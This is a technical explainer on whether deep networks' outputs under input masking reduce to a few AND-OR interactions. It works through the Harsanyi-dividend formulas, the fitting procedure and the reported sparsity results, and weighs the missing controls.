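# Do deep networks encode a small number of AND-OR interactions?

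## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to follow it?

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets them so that the function turns inputs, such as sentences or photographs, into useful outputs, such as a next word or a category. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network follows, and they can't simply be read off the parameters. The field of explainable AI tries to recover something like those rules. Much of this work scores how much each part of an input mattered or shows which images make a particular neuron respond.

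A research group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that a short list of simple rules accounts for nearly all the variation in a network's outputs when the parts of one input are covered up in every possible combination. An input with ten parts has 1,024 such versions, and the network computes an output for each. Each rule adds a particular amount if all the parts it lists are visible (AND) or if at least one of them is visible (OR). Adding up the amounts from the rules that apply to a version gives approximately the network's output for that version.

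In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, the group's August 2026 synthesis, Zhang, Ren and Lou report that an input needs only some tens of such rules. The average per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, which included image classifiers, language models of up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. They take the result to mean that symbolic patterns emerge in trained networks, and they suggest that people could inspect and tune a network's logic at the level of those patterns.

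### Variables, masking and the output score

In the sentence "Take it easy", for example, the three words are the input variables, the units that an experimenter either covers whole or leaves alone. N stands for the set of input variables and n for their number, so here n = 3. The experimenter decides what counts as a variable. In an image it is usually a patch, and in a language model's prompt it is usually a word or a phrase. A shape in one common 3D dataset consists of 2,500 points, which Zhang and colleagues bundle into eight to ten parts such as "front wheel" or "handle". Bundling keeps n small, which is necessary because each additional variable doubles the number of versions of the input to run. Ten variables give 1,024 versions, and twenty-five give more than 33 million, which Zhang and colleagues treat as too many to run.

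Most networks need a value in every position, so masking a variable means replacing its value with a baseline that stands for "nothing here". For a language model, the group replaces the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with one fixed baseline embedding. For tables of data it uses the variable's average over all samples, and for handwritten digits it uses a pixel value of zero. For 3D shapes it moves the masked points to the centre of the object. In the resulting masked sample, written x_S, the variables in the set S keep their values and all others have their baseline values.

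Finally, the method needs a single number to explain. A classifier outputs a probability for every category and a language model outputs one for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the experimenter picks one of these probabilities, usually that of the correct category or of the token the model predicts. The group converts that probability p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and calls the result the output score v. Log odds are 0 when p is 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about 4.6 at 99 per cent. They suit an account that adds effects together because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a sum of effects on a probability could exceed 100 per cent.

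Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network scores how calming a sentence is, and that it gives these outputs on the eight masked samples of "Take it easy":

| Words left unmasked | Output score v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| take | 0 |
| it | 0 |
| easy | 0.5 |
| take, it | 0 |
| take, easy | 0.5 |
| it, easy | 0.5 |
| take, it, easy | 2.5 |

Two effects reproduce the whole table. The word "easy" adds 0.5 wherever it appears, and the three words together add a further 2. The second effect is an AND interaction, meaning that it enters the output only when every variable in its set is unmasked. An interaction's order is the number of variables in its set, so the effect of "easy" has order one and that of the idiom has order three.

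An OR interaction adds its effect to the output when at least one variable in its set is unmasked. The group's usual example is a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make the review negative. OR interactions shorten the description, but AND interactions alone could describe the same effect. In this example, one OR term replaces three AND terms (an effect for each word, minus an effect for the pair), and a larger set would need more AND terms.

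With these terms the claim becomes precise. For one input x there are two short lists of sets of variables, Ω_and and Ω_or, with one number I(S) for each set S on them, such that for every set T of variables left unmasked,

v(x_T) ≈ v(x_∅) + Σ I_and(S) + Σ I_or(S).

Here v(x_∅) is the output when every variable is masked. The first sum runs over the sets in Ω_and that are contained in T, and the second over the sets in Ω_or that share at least one variable with T. The group calls the right-hand side an AND-OR logical model, and calls its agreement with the network on all 2^n masked samples universal matching. An interaction is salient if its effect exceeds a chosen threshold in absolute value, and sparsity means that few of the possible interactions are salient.

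The claim concerns one input at a time. All 2^n masked samples are versions of the same sentence or picture with different parts masked. Another input has its own lists of interactions and its own numbers.

### When effects do not add

If each input variable, such as a word in a sentence, made a fixed contribution to the network's score regardless of the others, there would be no interactions to study. One could predict the drop from masking several words together by masking them one at a time and adding up the drops.

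This procedure fails in the table above. Masking "take" lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, a drop of 2, and masking "it" also lowers the score by 2. These drops add up to 4, but masking both words lowers the score by only 2, because masking either one already removes the idiom. With an OR interaction, testing words one at a time underestimates their joint effect instead. If only "boring" or only "disappointing" is masked, the other word keeps the review negative. Both words therefore seem not to matter, although masking them together removes the whole effect.

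The same difficulty affects any explanation that gives each variable a single number. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, measured how badly such numbers reproduce a network's outputs on masked samples. For a small network they trained on census data, the mean squared error was 55.6 with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among variables. With a full set of AND interactions it was about 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error. Shapley values are meant to divide up the output on the complete input, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it shows how much of a network's behaviour under masking a list of n numbers can leave out.

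### From cooperative games to neural networks

The mathematics comes from economics. Cooperative game theory studies players who can form coalitions, and describes a game by a function v that gives the amount each coalition can secure for itself. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the Shapley value as the amount a single player may reasonably expect from such a game. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) recounts that John Harsanyi introduced a related notion in 1959, the dividend of a coalition, which is the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions within it do not already account for. For two players i and j the dividend is v(ij) − v(i) − v(j). If one partner can earn 10 alone, the other 20 alone, and both together 50, their joint dividend is 20. Dividends can be negative, when people do worse together than apart. Harsanyi showed that dividing every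 dividend equally among the members of its coalition yields the Shapley value, so the two partners get 20 and 30.

In a network, the players are the input variables, and the worth of a coalition is the network's output on the masked sample. The dividend of a set of variables is then its AND interaction. The papers on networks usually cite a later article for the dividend, Harsanyi's *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963).

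The translation also shows that a Shapley value discards which group produces a joint effect, because it divides the effect among individuals. The dividend assigns the whole effect to the group. In the invented example, the Shapley value splits the idiom's effect of 2 into three equal shares of about 0.67. Adding the shares of "take" and "it" predicts a score of 1.33 for the fragment "take it", but the network gives 0.

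In a preprint from November 2021, Ren and colleagues in Shanghai found that most dividends were close to zero in networks trained for sentiment analysis, grammaticality judgements, image recognition and tabular data. For most networks, between 10 and 100 interactions were enough to approximate the outputs on all masked samples. They called these interactions "causal patterns", with the caveat that they meant mathematical causality between a network's input and its output. Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) used the term "inference patterns" instead in the abstract of the conference version, which has the same title.

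Two papers extended the idea in early 2023. In February, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) tested whether the same interactions appear across different inputs and different networks. In April, Li and Zhang's technical note *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* defined OR interactions alongside AND interactions and summarised methods from a project on a Go-playing network.

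Up to this point, the group had seen sparsity only in experiments. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) then proved a theorem in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, which the group's later papers cite by its publication year, 2024. The theorem derives sparsity from three conditions: the network has no interactions above a certain order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that confidence does not collapse under masking. The synthesis of August 2026 replaces these with two conditions on how the average output changes with the number of unmasked variables, and tests them on current language models. Nearly all of this literature comes from one laboratory, and each paper relies on the ones before it.

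### Three claims in one

The sentence "a network's outputs come from a few AND and OR interactions that it encodes" contains three assertions, which have different kinds of support.

One claim is that the match is exact, which is a theorem when one keeps all 2^n AND interactions. The theorem holds for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers, because the definition of the effects converts the 2^n outputs into 2^n effects without losing information. Ren and colleagues presented the exact match in 2021 as a guarantee that their graph of interactions has the same logic as the network, but that does not follow from an identity that holds for any function. The match is also not a prediction in the ordinary sense, because computing the full set of effects already requires the network's output on every masked sample. Once one drops the small effects, the match is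 only approximate. Zhang and colleagues fit their effects with a tolerance of 2 per cent of the average gap between the output on a complete input and the output on a fully masked one.

Sparsity is the substantive part of the claim, because that algebra does not guarantee that the interactions are few. Most functions are not sparse. The effect of a set of ten variables adds and subtracts 1,024 different outputs, so if each output carried independent random noise of size 1, the noise in that effect would be about 32. Large effects would appear everywhere, most of all at high orders. Trained networks instead show a few dozen salient effects, which suggests that their outputs change in a regular way under masking.

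Still, the number of interactions depends partly on how they are calculated. Ren and colleagues noted at the outset that sparsity also depends on the choice of baseline values, and they adjusted those values to increase it. Including OR interactions gives about twice as many available effects as outputs, so many different sets of effects match the outputs equally well. The group's procedure then looks for a set whose absolute effects have a small sum, which favours short lists of interactions.

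The strongest claim is that the network encodes these interactions, and the group itself has been ambivalent about it. Li and Zhang warned in 2023 that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, with no meaningful concept behind them. They proposed that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs of the same category and across networks with the same task, and consistently push towards the same answer. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) were stricter in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*. To them, interactions that do not carry over to other networks do not look like faithful concepts, even when they are sparse and match the network's output on every masked sample.

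The 2026 synthesis makes a stronger claim in its main text, where Zhang and colleagues propose treating AND and OR interactions as primitive inference patterns encoded by the network as a whole rather than by particular neurons or circuits. In their discussion, they concede that other representations are possible and that theirs is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Their representation is a projection of what the network does onto the space of interactions.

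## How are AND and OR interactions computed from a network's outputs?

The interactions are calculated using only the network's output scores on the 2^n masked samples. With AND interactions alone, these scores determine the effects uniquely. If the output is split between AND and OR interactions, infinitely many solutions fit the scores, and the researchers choose among them by minimizing the total size of the effects.

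### The AND formula

The AND interaction of a set S is an alternating sum of outputs over all subsets T of S, where |S| stands for the number of variables in S:

I_and(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T)

The formula adds the output with all of S unmasked, subtracts the outputs with one variable of S masked, adds those with two masked, and so on. Variables outside S stay masked. For a single variable i, the formula gives v(x_{i}) − v(x_∅), the change in the score when i is unmasked in an otherwise masked input. For a pair, it gives the two-partner dividend plus a fourth term, v(x_∅), because a network's score on a fully masked input can be nonzero.

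With the invented scores for "Take it easy", the effect of all three words together is 2.5 − (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (0 + 0 + 0.5) − 0 = 2. The effect of the pair "it, easy" is 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

The formula is more intuitive when read through a property that Li and Zhang list in their technical note of April 2023. When a variable is added to a set, the interaction of the larger set equals the original set's interaction with that variable present, minus its interaction with that variable masked. With "take" present, the pair "it, easy" has an interaction of 2.5 − 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 2. With "take" masked, its interaction is 0, so the third-order effect is 2. A second-order interaction therefore measures how much one variable changes the effect of another, and a third-order interaction measures how much a third variable changes that influence.

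### Why the effects always reproduce the outputs

Universal matching for AND interactions says that for every set T of unmasked variables, the effects of all the subsets of T add up to v(x_T). To prove it, substitute the formula for each effect and collect the terms that contain the same output v(x_L):

Σ_{S⊆T} I_and(S) = Σ_{L⊆T} v(x_L) · Σ_{L⊆S⊆T} (−1)^(|S|−|L|)

The inner sum runs over the sets S between L and T. Each S consists of L plus m of the d = |T| − |L| variables that are in T but not in L. There are C(d, m) such sets for each m, so the inner sum is Σ_m C(d, m)(−1)^m, the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)^d. This is 0 when d ≥ 1. When d = 0, L is T and the sum is 1, so every output except v(x_T) cancels.

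No other set of AND effects has this property. The matching condition for T = ∅ fixes I_and(∅) = v(x_∅). If we then take the sets T in order of increasing size, each condition contains only one new unknown, I_and(T), because earlier steps have fixed all the other effects in it. Each of the 2^n conditions therefore determines exactly one of the 2^n effects. In their sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues first subtract v(x_∅) from every output so that the empty set has an effect of zero. This doesn't change the other effects, because a constant cancels out of every alternating sum over a non-empty set.

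The proof does not assume that v is a neural network, so an exact match is not evidence about what a network has learned. Suppose someone mistypes the table for "Take it easy" and enters 7 instead of 0 as the score of the fragment "take it". The formula now gives that pair an effect of 7 and the three words together an effect of −5. The effects still add up to the complete sentence's score, 0.5 + 7 − 5 = 2.5, and they reproduce the whole mistyped table exactly, just as the earlier effects reproduced the original.

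Because of the same generality, the group can also decompose scores other than a network's final output. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, train a linear classifier on the features of an intermediate layer and extract interactions from the classifier's log odds. For language models, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, explain a sequence of target tokens using a score that sums the log odds of each token given the ones before it. Universal matching holds for both scores.

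The group's papers use "universal matching" for both this identity and the approximate match from a few salient effects, which can mislead readers. Chen and colleagues state both in one theorem and call it a corollary of the proven sparsity, although only the approximation depends on sparsity.

In their paper on fine-tuning, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues test fidelity by comparing language models with their logical models on every masked sample, and find errors tightly concentrated around zero. If a logical model keeps every effect, the algebra guarantees this match, up to whatever error the fitting procedure permits. The comparison is evidence about the network only if the experimenter has first dropped most of the effects.

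### OR interactions swap masked and unmasked

For a non-empty set S, the OR interaction is

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_{N∖T})

where N∖T means all the variables except those in T. The AND formula starts from a fully masked input and reveals the variables of S, whereas this one starts from the complete input and masks them. For a single variable it gives v(x_N) − v(x_{N∖{i}}), the drop in the score when only i is masked.

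An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and visible states of each variable swapped. An OR interaction adds an amount a to the output when at least one variable in its set is visible. This is the same as always adding a, then subtracting it when all the variables are masked, which is an AND condition on the masked states.

Let w(L) = v(x_{N∖L}) be the output when the variables in L are masked. Applying the AND formula to w gives −I_or(S). Chen and colleagues note this equivalence in a footnote, where they treat a variable's baseline value as its presence and its original value as its absence.

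The swap also gives a short proof that OR effects reproduce the outputs. Universal matching for w says that v(x_T) equals v(x_N) minus the OR effects of all non-empty sets that are entirely masked. When T is empty, every set is entirely masked, so v(x_∅) equals v(x_N) minus all the OR effects. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S)

so the output is the fully masked score plus the effects of all sets with at least one visible variable. Uniqueness carries over in the same way. Any table of outputs therefore has one exact description in AND terms and another in OR terms, but their lengths can be very different.

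If a score is 1 when at least one of three variables is unmasked and 0 otherwise, describing it takes seven non-zero AND effects but only one OR effect. Each variable has an AND effect of 1 − 0 = 1. Each pair has an effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which corrects for counting the two variables separately. All three together have an effect of 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1, because the three pair effects subtract too much. A score that is 1 only when all three variables are unmasked takes one AND effect or seven OR effects.

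| Score on three variables | AND effects | OR effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one is unmasked | +1 for each variable, −1 for each pair, +1 for all three | +1 for all three |
| 1 only if all are unmasked | +1 for all three | +1 for each variable, −1 for each pair, +1 for all three |

Describing "take it easy" requires two AND effects, but seven effects if one uses only OR effects. With m variables, the longer description has 2^m − 1 terms, which is 1,023 for ten variables.

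Chen and colleagues argue that the proven sparsity of AND interactions also indicates that networks have few OR interactions, because swapping masked and unmasked states turns one kind into the other. The proof carries over only if the network also meets its conditions after the swap, since a function can be sparse in one description and not in the other. For example, a pure AND of ten variables has only one nonzero effect when described with AND interactions, but all its effects are nonzero when it is described with OR interactions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together.

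### Splitting each output in two

A network's output may well contain effects of both kinds, in which case either description alone would be needlessly long. Li and Zhang's note introduced the first method for extracting both at once. It divides each output into two parts, v(x_T) = v_and(x_T) + v_or(x_T), and then applies the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second. To search over the possible divisions, they write the parts as

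v_and(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) − γ_T

with one adjustable number γ_T for each masked sample. If γ_T is 0.5 v(x_T) everywhere, the AND part receives the whole output. If it is −0.5 v(x_T) everywhere, the OR part does.

Every choice of the γ values reproduces the outputs exactly, because each formula reproduces its own part and the parts add up to v. Chen and colleagues remark that the match holds even when the search for good values fails. A perfect match therefore can't show that a division is the right one, and the method needs another criterion. Li and Zhang minimise the summed absolute effects,

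Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

The extraction then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on all 2^n masked samples and record the output scores.
2. Set every γ_T to zero, so that each part gets half of every output.
3. Compute all the AND effects from one part and all the OR effects from the other.
4. Add up their absolute values, adjust the γ values to lower the total, and go back to step 3 until the total stops falling.

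For the OR of three variables in the table, the search starts from an even split, which gives seven AND effects and one OR effect, each of size 0.5, for a total of 4. Moving everything to the AND part would raise the total to 7. The search instead moves everything to the OR part, which leaves a single OR effect and a total of 1.

The criterion of minimising the total absolute size of the effects comes from lasso regression, a statistical method that penalises the absolute sizes of coefficients and so drives many of them to exactly zero. The goal is to have as few non-zero effects as possible, but minimising their number directly is much harder, so the total is used instead. Chen and colleagues justify the criterion by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful.

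They illustrate the choice with a small logical function of five variables, the sum of x₁∧x₂∧x₃, x₂∧x₃, x₃∧x₄ and x₄∨x₅, where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. One can describe it with three AND effects and one OR effect, or with six AND effects after rewriting x₄∨x₅ as x₄ + x₅ − x₄∧x₅. Each effect has size 1, so the first description has a total of 4 and the second a total of 6. The first is therefore better by this criterion.

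Joint extraction can return the all-AND or the all-OR description, so its smallest total can never exceed the total of either. A list that includes OR terms may be shorter partly because the method can use more kinds of term. Joint extraction also changes what an AND effect means, because I_and(S) is then the Harsanyi dividend of v_and, a quantity determined by the fitting procedure, rather than of the network's output v.

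Both Cheng and colleagues and the fine-tuning paper assign the score of the fully masked input to the AND part and set v_or(x_∅) to zero. This choice is a convention, since moving a constant between the parts doesn't change the effect of any non-empty set.

### Small irregularities become large effects

Chen and colleagues prove that if each output carries an independent random error with variance σ², the effect of a set S has an error with variance 2^|S|σ², for both AND and OR interactions. The variances add whether the outputs enter with a plus or a minus sign. The typical error is therefore 2σ for a pair of variables, 4σ for a set of four, and 32σ for a set of ten.

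A trained network normally gives the same output for the same masked sample, so "noise" here means small, irregular differences in output between masked samples. Treating these differences as independent is an idealisation. For example, an error that is a sum of separate contributions from each variable cancels out of every interaction of order two or higher.

Still, the amplification can make small irregularities in the outputs count as salient interactions. In their August 2026 synthesis, Zhang and colleagues count an interaction as salient when its effect exceeds 2 per cent of the average gap between the outputs for complete and fully masked inputs. Independent irregularities of 0.5 per cent of that gap would give a ten-variable set a typical effect of 16 per cent of the gap, eight times the threshold.

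Li and Zhang's procedure therefore adds a small correction, ε_T, to each output v(x_T) before splitting it. The optimiser chooses the corrections together with the γ values to lower the same total. Li and Zhang suggested allowing corrections of up to 5 per cent of the gap between the outputs on the complete input and the fully masked one. Cheng and colleagues used 4 per cent for their intermediate-layer scores, and Chen and colleagues used 2 per cent. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) still used the split into two halves, with a 2 per cent correction.

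The papers also describe the purpose of the correction differently. Li and Zhang present it as accepting a slightly worse match in exchange for a shorter explanation, while the later papers describe it as removing noise. Li and Zhang's description is more accurate, because the procedure doesn't distinguish noise from small genuine effects. It removes whatever variation within the limit would add most to the total.

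A limit on the corrections still allows much larger changes in the effects. Corrections of 2 per cent of the gap, if their signs alternate, can change the AND effect of a ten-variable set by 0.02 × 1,024, or about 20 times the gap. They would change lower-order effects less, because those add up fewer outputs. A tolerance that looks negligible in a plot of the outputs can therefore determine whether a high-order interaction appears in the list.

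### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues state the problem more directly in the August synthesis. They drop the split and search over the effects themselves, minimising

Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

subject to |h(x_T) − v(x_T)| ≤ ε for every masked sample, where h is the output of the AND-OR logical model and ε is the error tolerance.

This is the earlier problem in another form, provided the limit on the error is the same. Any effects that satisfy the constraint define an AND part and an OR part, and the difference between h and v serves as the correction. The newer formulation makes it clearer that the result is a fit with a permitted error.

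The earlier papers based the tolerance on the gap for the input being explained, but the synthesis sets it at 2 per cent of the average gap over inputs. An input whose own gap is a tenth of the average therefore gets a tolerance of 20 per cent of its gap. Such an input can have few fitted effects simply because the tolerance is large.

The guarantee also covers only the model with all its fitted effects. If an experimenter drops the effects below the salience threshold, the error can exceed ε, because hundreds of small effects may add up.

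### Many lists fit equally well

For ten input variables, a description that uses both AND and OR interactions has 2,047 unknowns: an AND effect and an OR effect for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of variables, plus a constant. Matching all 1,024 outputs exactly leaves 1,023 of these unknowns free, and tolerating some error allows an even wider choice of values.

Sometimes several descriptions have the same total, so the penalty can't distinguish them. For a single variable, "all of the set is unmasked" and "at least one of the set is unmasked" are the same condition, so first-order AND and OR effects are identical. The 0.5 that "easy" adds could be an AND effect, an OR effect or 0.25 of each, with the same total. This ambiguity is harmless if one merges the two effects before counting.

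A more serious ambiguity arises when two words each add 1 to the score independently, so that the score is 0 with neither word, 1 with one and 2 with both. The obvious description has two first-order effects of 1 and no interaction between the words. But an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 1 on the pair give identical scores, because either word triggers the OR effect and both together also trigger the AND effect. Each description has two terms and a total of 2, so they tie on both the criterion and the number of terms. Mixtures of the two have the same total but more terms.

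Each word's Shapley value is 1 in every version, because an OR effect, like an AND effect, is divided equally among the words in its set. The outputs therefore determine how much credit each word gets, but in this case neither the outputs nor the penalty determines whether the words work separately or as a pair.

To measure how much the starting values of γ matter in practice, Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then extracted interactions twice from the same network and the same sentence, using different starting values each time. Of the 100 strongest interactions of each kind in one run, only 21 per cent also appeared in the other.

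Fixing each list at 100 interactions probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a sentence with fewer than 100 substantial interactions would have the rest of its list filled with small effects in an arbitrary order. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because even the five strongest interactions differed between runs in an example from the paper.

They attribute the difference to separate local minima with similar totals. But the total is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions in the γ values, so it is convex and all its local minima have the same value. If two runs end at different γ values, either both reached the same minimum total or at least one stopped too early. Starting every run at zero, as Li and Zhang suggest, makes the result repeatable, but that convention then determines which of the tied solutions is chosen.

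Chen and colleagues address this by extracting interactions from several networks at once. For each set of variables, their main penalty counts only the largest absolute effect across the networks, so once one network has a strong effect on a set, the others can have equally strong effects on it without increasing this penalty. With this penalty alone, the optimiser could shift parts of the strong effects into many smaller ones that this penalty doesn't count, so they add a second, weaker penalty on all the effects. They also give the networks a common set of γ values and limit how far each network's values can differ from it.

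To compare two networks, Li and colleagues use a variant that accounts for the sign of each effect. They add up the absolute values of all the effects in both networks, then add the absolute values of the largest positive and largest negative effects on each set. If each network has a single effect of size 1, the total is 3 if the two effects have the same set and sign, and 4 if they differ in either.

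Under either scheme, the interactions extracted from one network depend on which other network the experimenter pairs it with. The schemes also favor agreement between the two networks, so the overlap they find shows how similarly the networks can be described. Extracting interactions from each network separately might find less overlap.

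## How few interactions do real networks show?

One way to measure sparsity is to rank an input's interactions by effect size and count those above a threshold. The other is to keep only the strongest interactions and check how closely they reproduce the network's outputs on masked samples. The Shanghai group's counts have stayed between about 10 and 100 per input since its first papers, while the networks have grown from small classifiers to language models with 14 billion parameters. But the counting rules have changed, and few of the measurements include a comparison that would show whether these counts are surprisingly low.

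### The first counts

For eight small networks, Ren and colleagues plotted the effects of 256 to 4,096 possible AND interactions per input, from strongest to weakest. All eight curves fell steeply and then stayed close to zero.

These effects were plain Harsanyi dividends. Ren and colleagues shortened the list by dropping weak interactions, but they did not refit the rest because they thought freely optimised effects would lack a clear meaning. The later fitting procedure, with its OR terms and error tolerance, therefore can't be the whole reason the lists are short. The researchers could still choose the baseline values, and in 20 samples of television news data, baselines tuned for sparsity produced fewer strong effects than simple averages did.

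To measure how much a short list explained, they added up the absolute effects on the list and divided this total by the sum of the total and the list's error on the complete input. The ratio was 99 per cent for one sentence, 96 per cent for a film review and 98 per cent for an image of a digit. The measure is generous because positive and negative effects can cancel, so their absolute total can be much larger than the output they explain. If the absolute effects on the list add up to 100 and the network's output is 6, a list that misses the output by 5 still scores 95 per cent. The ratio also leaves out the list's errors on masked samples.

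Li and Zhang extended the measurements to wireless signal strengths, tic-tac-toe boards, photographs of faces and 3D models of motorbikes. They introduced a fixed rule that counts an interaction as salient if its effect exceeds 5 per cent of the largest effect on the same input. They found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, and give this single range for all their networks. For the images and 3D shapes, they used eight to ten parts as variables. Eighty interactions would be 31 per cent of the possible AND interactions among eight parts, but 8 per cent of those among ten.

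They also extracted interactions from the language model OPT-1.3B for the prompt "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores", which the model continued with "glucoses". The word "Diabetes" alone added 3.10 to the log odds of "glucoses", and the pair "body, stores" added 3.08. All three words together had a further effect of −2.01, so the word and the pair together raise the log odds by less than their separate effects would suggest.

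### The measurements of August 2026

Zhang and colleagues covered a much wider range of networks:

- **Images:** VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet, all standard image classifiers, on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, one per category.
- **Text:** five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, several smaller models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4, on 100 sentences about subjects such as global trade, public health and monetary policy.
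- **3D shapes:** PointNet, a classifier of point clouds, on 100 motorbikes.

The experiments used ten variables for each image or sentence and nine for each motorbike. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model. Ten variables allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions, so these averages are about 0.5 to 4 per cent of the candidates.

To test fidelity, the researchers kept the 100 strongest interactions for each input and discarded the rest. They added one constant per input to make the average error zero. They then compared the shortened logical model with the network on every masked sample and calculated R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the model reproduces. A model that predicts each input's average output for all its masked samples has an R² of 0, and a perfect model has an R² of 1. The shortened model's R² was 0.997,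 plus or minus 0.002 across models.

An R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3 per cent of the variance in the outputs unexplained, so the typical error is about 5.5 per cent (the square root of 0.003) of the outputs' typical spread. This is a close match, and R² is a more demanding test than the 2023 ratio because it includes all the masked samples.

The R² is based on a list of 100 interactions, which is more than the highest average count of salient ones, so it does not show how well the salient interactions alone would match the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also add up the squared errors over all inputs before calculating R². An input whose outputs vary a tenth as much as another's therefore has a hundredth of the weight, and a poor match on inputs that masking barely affects would hardly lower the R².

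### What would other functions score?

To know whether 0.997 is impressive, one needs to know what a function without any special logical structure would score on the same test.

If the network's outputs were replaced with 1,024 independent random numbers, the least structured case, a list of 100 terms chosen in advance would explain about a tenth of their variance. This is because the numbers can vary around their average in 1,023 independent ways, and the list can fit 100 of them. Choosing the best 100 of the 2,046 terms after seeing the numbers would explain more, but even with some 10^172 possible lists, a counting argument limits R² to about 0.7. The networks' outputs under masking are therefore far from random.

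However, functions much simpler than the proposed logical models could also pass. If each of ten variables contributed a fixed amount to the score, there would be at most ten interactions, all of order one. The lowest average count reported in 2026 is 10.2, about what such an additive function would give. If every pair of variables also had its own AND effect, there would be 10 + 45 = 55 terms. A list of 100 interactions could include all of them and reach an R² of 1.

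A high R² with 100 terms is therefore expected both from a network that combines words in longer phrases and from one that only adds up the effects of single words and pairs. Fitting the 55 low-order terms to the same outputs could distinguish these cases. An R² of 0.99 would mean that the longer AND-OR list adds little, while an R² of only 0.8 would mean that higher-order interactions clearly matter. Zhang and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with an additive model in their main text and methods.

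Two studies give some reason to expect low-order terms to do well. In their sparsity proof, Ren and colleagues found that high-order interactions in three language models usually had effects close to zero. Zhang and colleagues, comparing pairs of language models, likewise describe interactions of orders eight to ten as extremely sparse.

In the 2023 conference paper, Ren and colleagues compared the complete set of AND effects with the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to pairs or triples of variables. This comparison does not show how well a few AND interactions would do against a few pairs, because the complete set matches the masked outputs by algebra, while the index, like Shapley values, isn't designed to fit them. For one network trained on the television data, the mean squared error was 125.5 with ordinary Shapley values and 182.0 with the index for pairs. A model with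 pairs fitted to the outputs could not do worse than an additive one, because it could set every pair effect to zero.

### Scoring the fit on the outputs that produced it

The 2026 procedure fits the interactions to all the masked outputs of an input and then scores them on the same outputs. The tolerance already guarantees that the full list matches these outputs closely, so the R² measures how much accuracy the researchers lose by compressing the list to 100 terms. It doesn't directly test how well the interactions predict outputs that weren't used in the fit.

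A test of prediction would fit the interactions to the outputs for some of the masks, say 700 of the 1,024, and use them to predict the other 324 outputs. The AND formula alone can't do this, because computing the effect of all ten variables together requires every output. The fitting procedure can, because it only needs to find a set of effects with a small total that matches the outputs it has. If the network's behaviour comes from a few dozen interactions, the predictions should be good. Zhang and colleagues describe no test of this kind in the article's main text or methods.

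The lack of a test on held-out masks matters less than it would if the shortened model had as many adjustable numbers as data points. It has 101 for 1,024 outputs, and the random case shows that it could not have reached 0.997 by fitting noise. Held-out masks would be most useful for comparing models. A second-order model might predict unseen outputs as well as the AND-OR list or better, even if it fits the seen ones slightly worse.

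Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective encourages sparsity, and they treat it as an open question whether the learned interactions are sparse in practice. The high R² supports their conclusion that they are, since no objective could compress arbitrary outputs this well.

### Which controls have researchers reported?

The most direct control is to test whether the method recovers interactions that are already known. Ren and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce functions they had built from known AND and OR patterns. They compared the list of true patterns with an equally long list of the strongest extracted interactions, dividing the number of patterns on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, where 1 means identical lists. Competing interaction measures scored between 0.35 and 0.90.

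This is good evidence that the AND formula finds a short list of interactions when a short list is correct. But the functions were sparse by design, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method would give a long list for a network that encodes many interactions.

If a network that had memorised random labels also had only 50 salient interactions, a low count would not be a sign of meaningful learning. Li and Zhang came close to testing this when they trained a small network on the wireless data after giving a portion of the samples random labels. As they increased that portion, the interactions recurred less from one input to another and pushed less consistently towards the same answer. But they didn't report how many salient interactions the networks had.

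In the 2024 proof paper, Ren and colleagues trained a network on a parity task, which asks whether the number of ones in a ten-digit sequence is odd or even. The answer depends on every digit, so no small group of digits is enough to determine it. They noted that the network's interactions might not be sparse. They measured a quantity that appears in their theorem but did not report how many interactions the network had.

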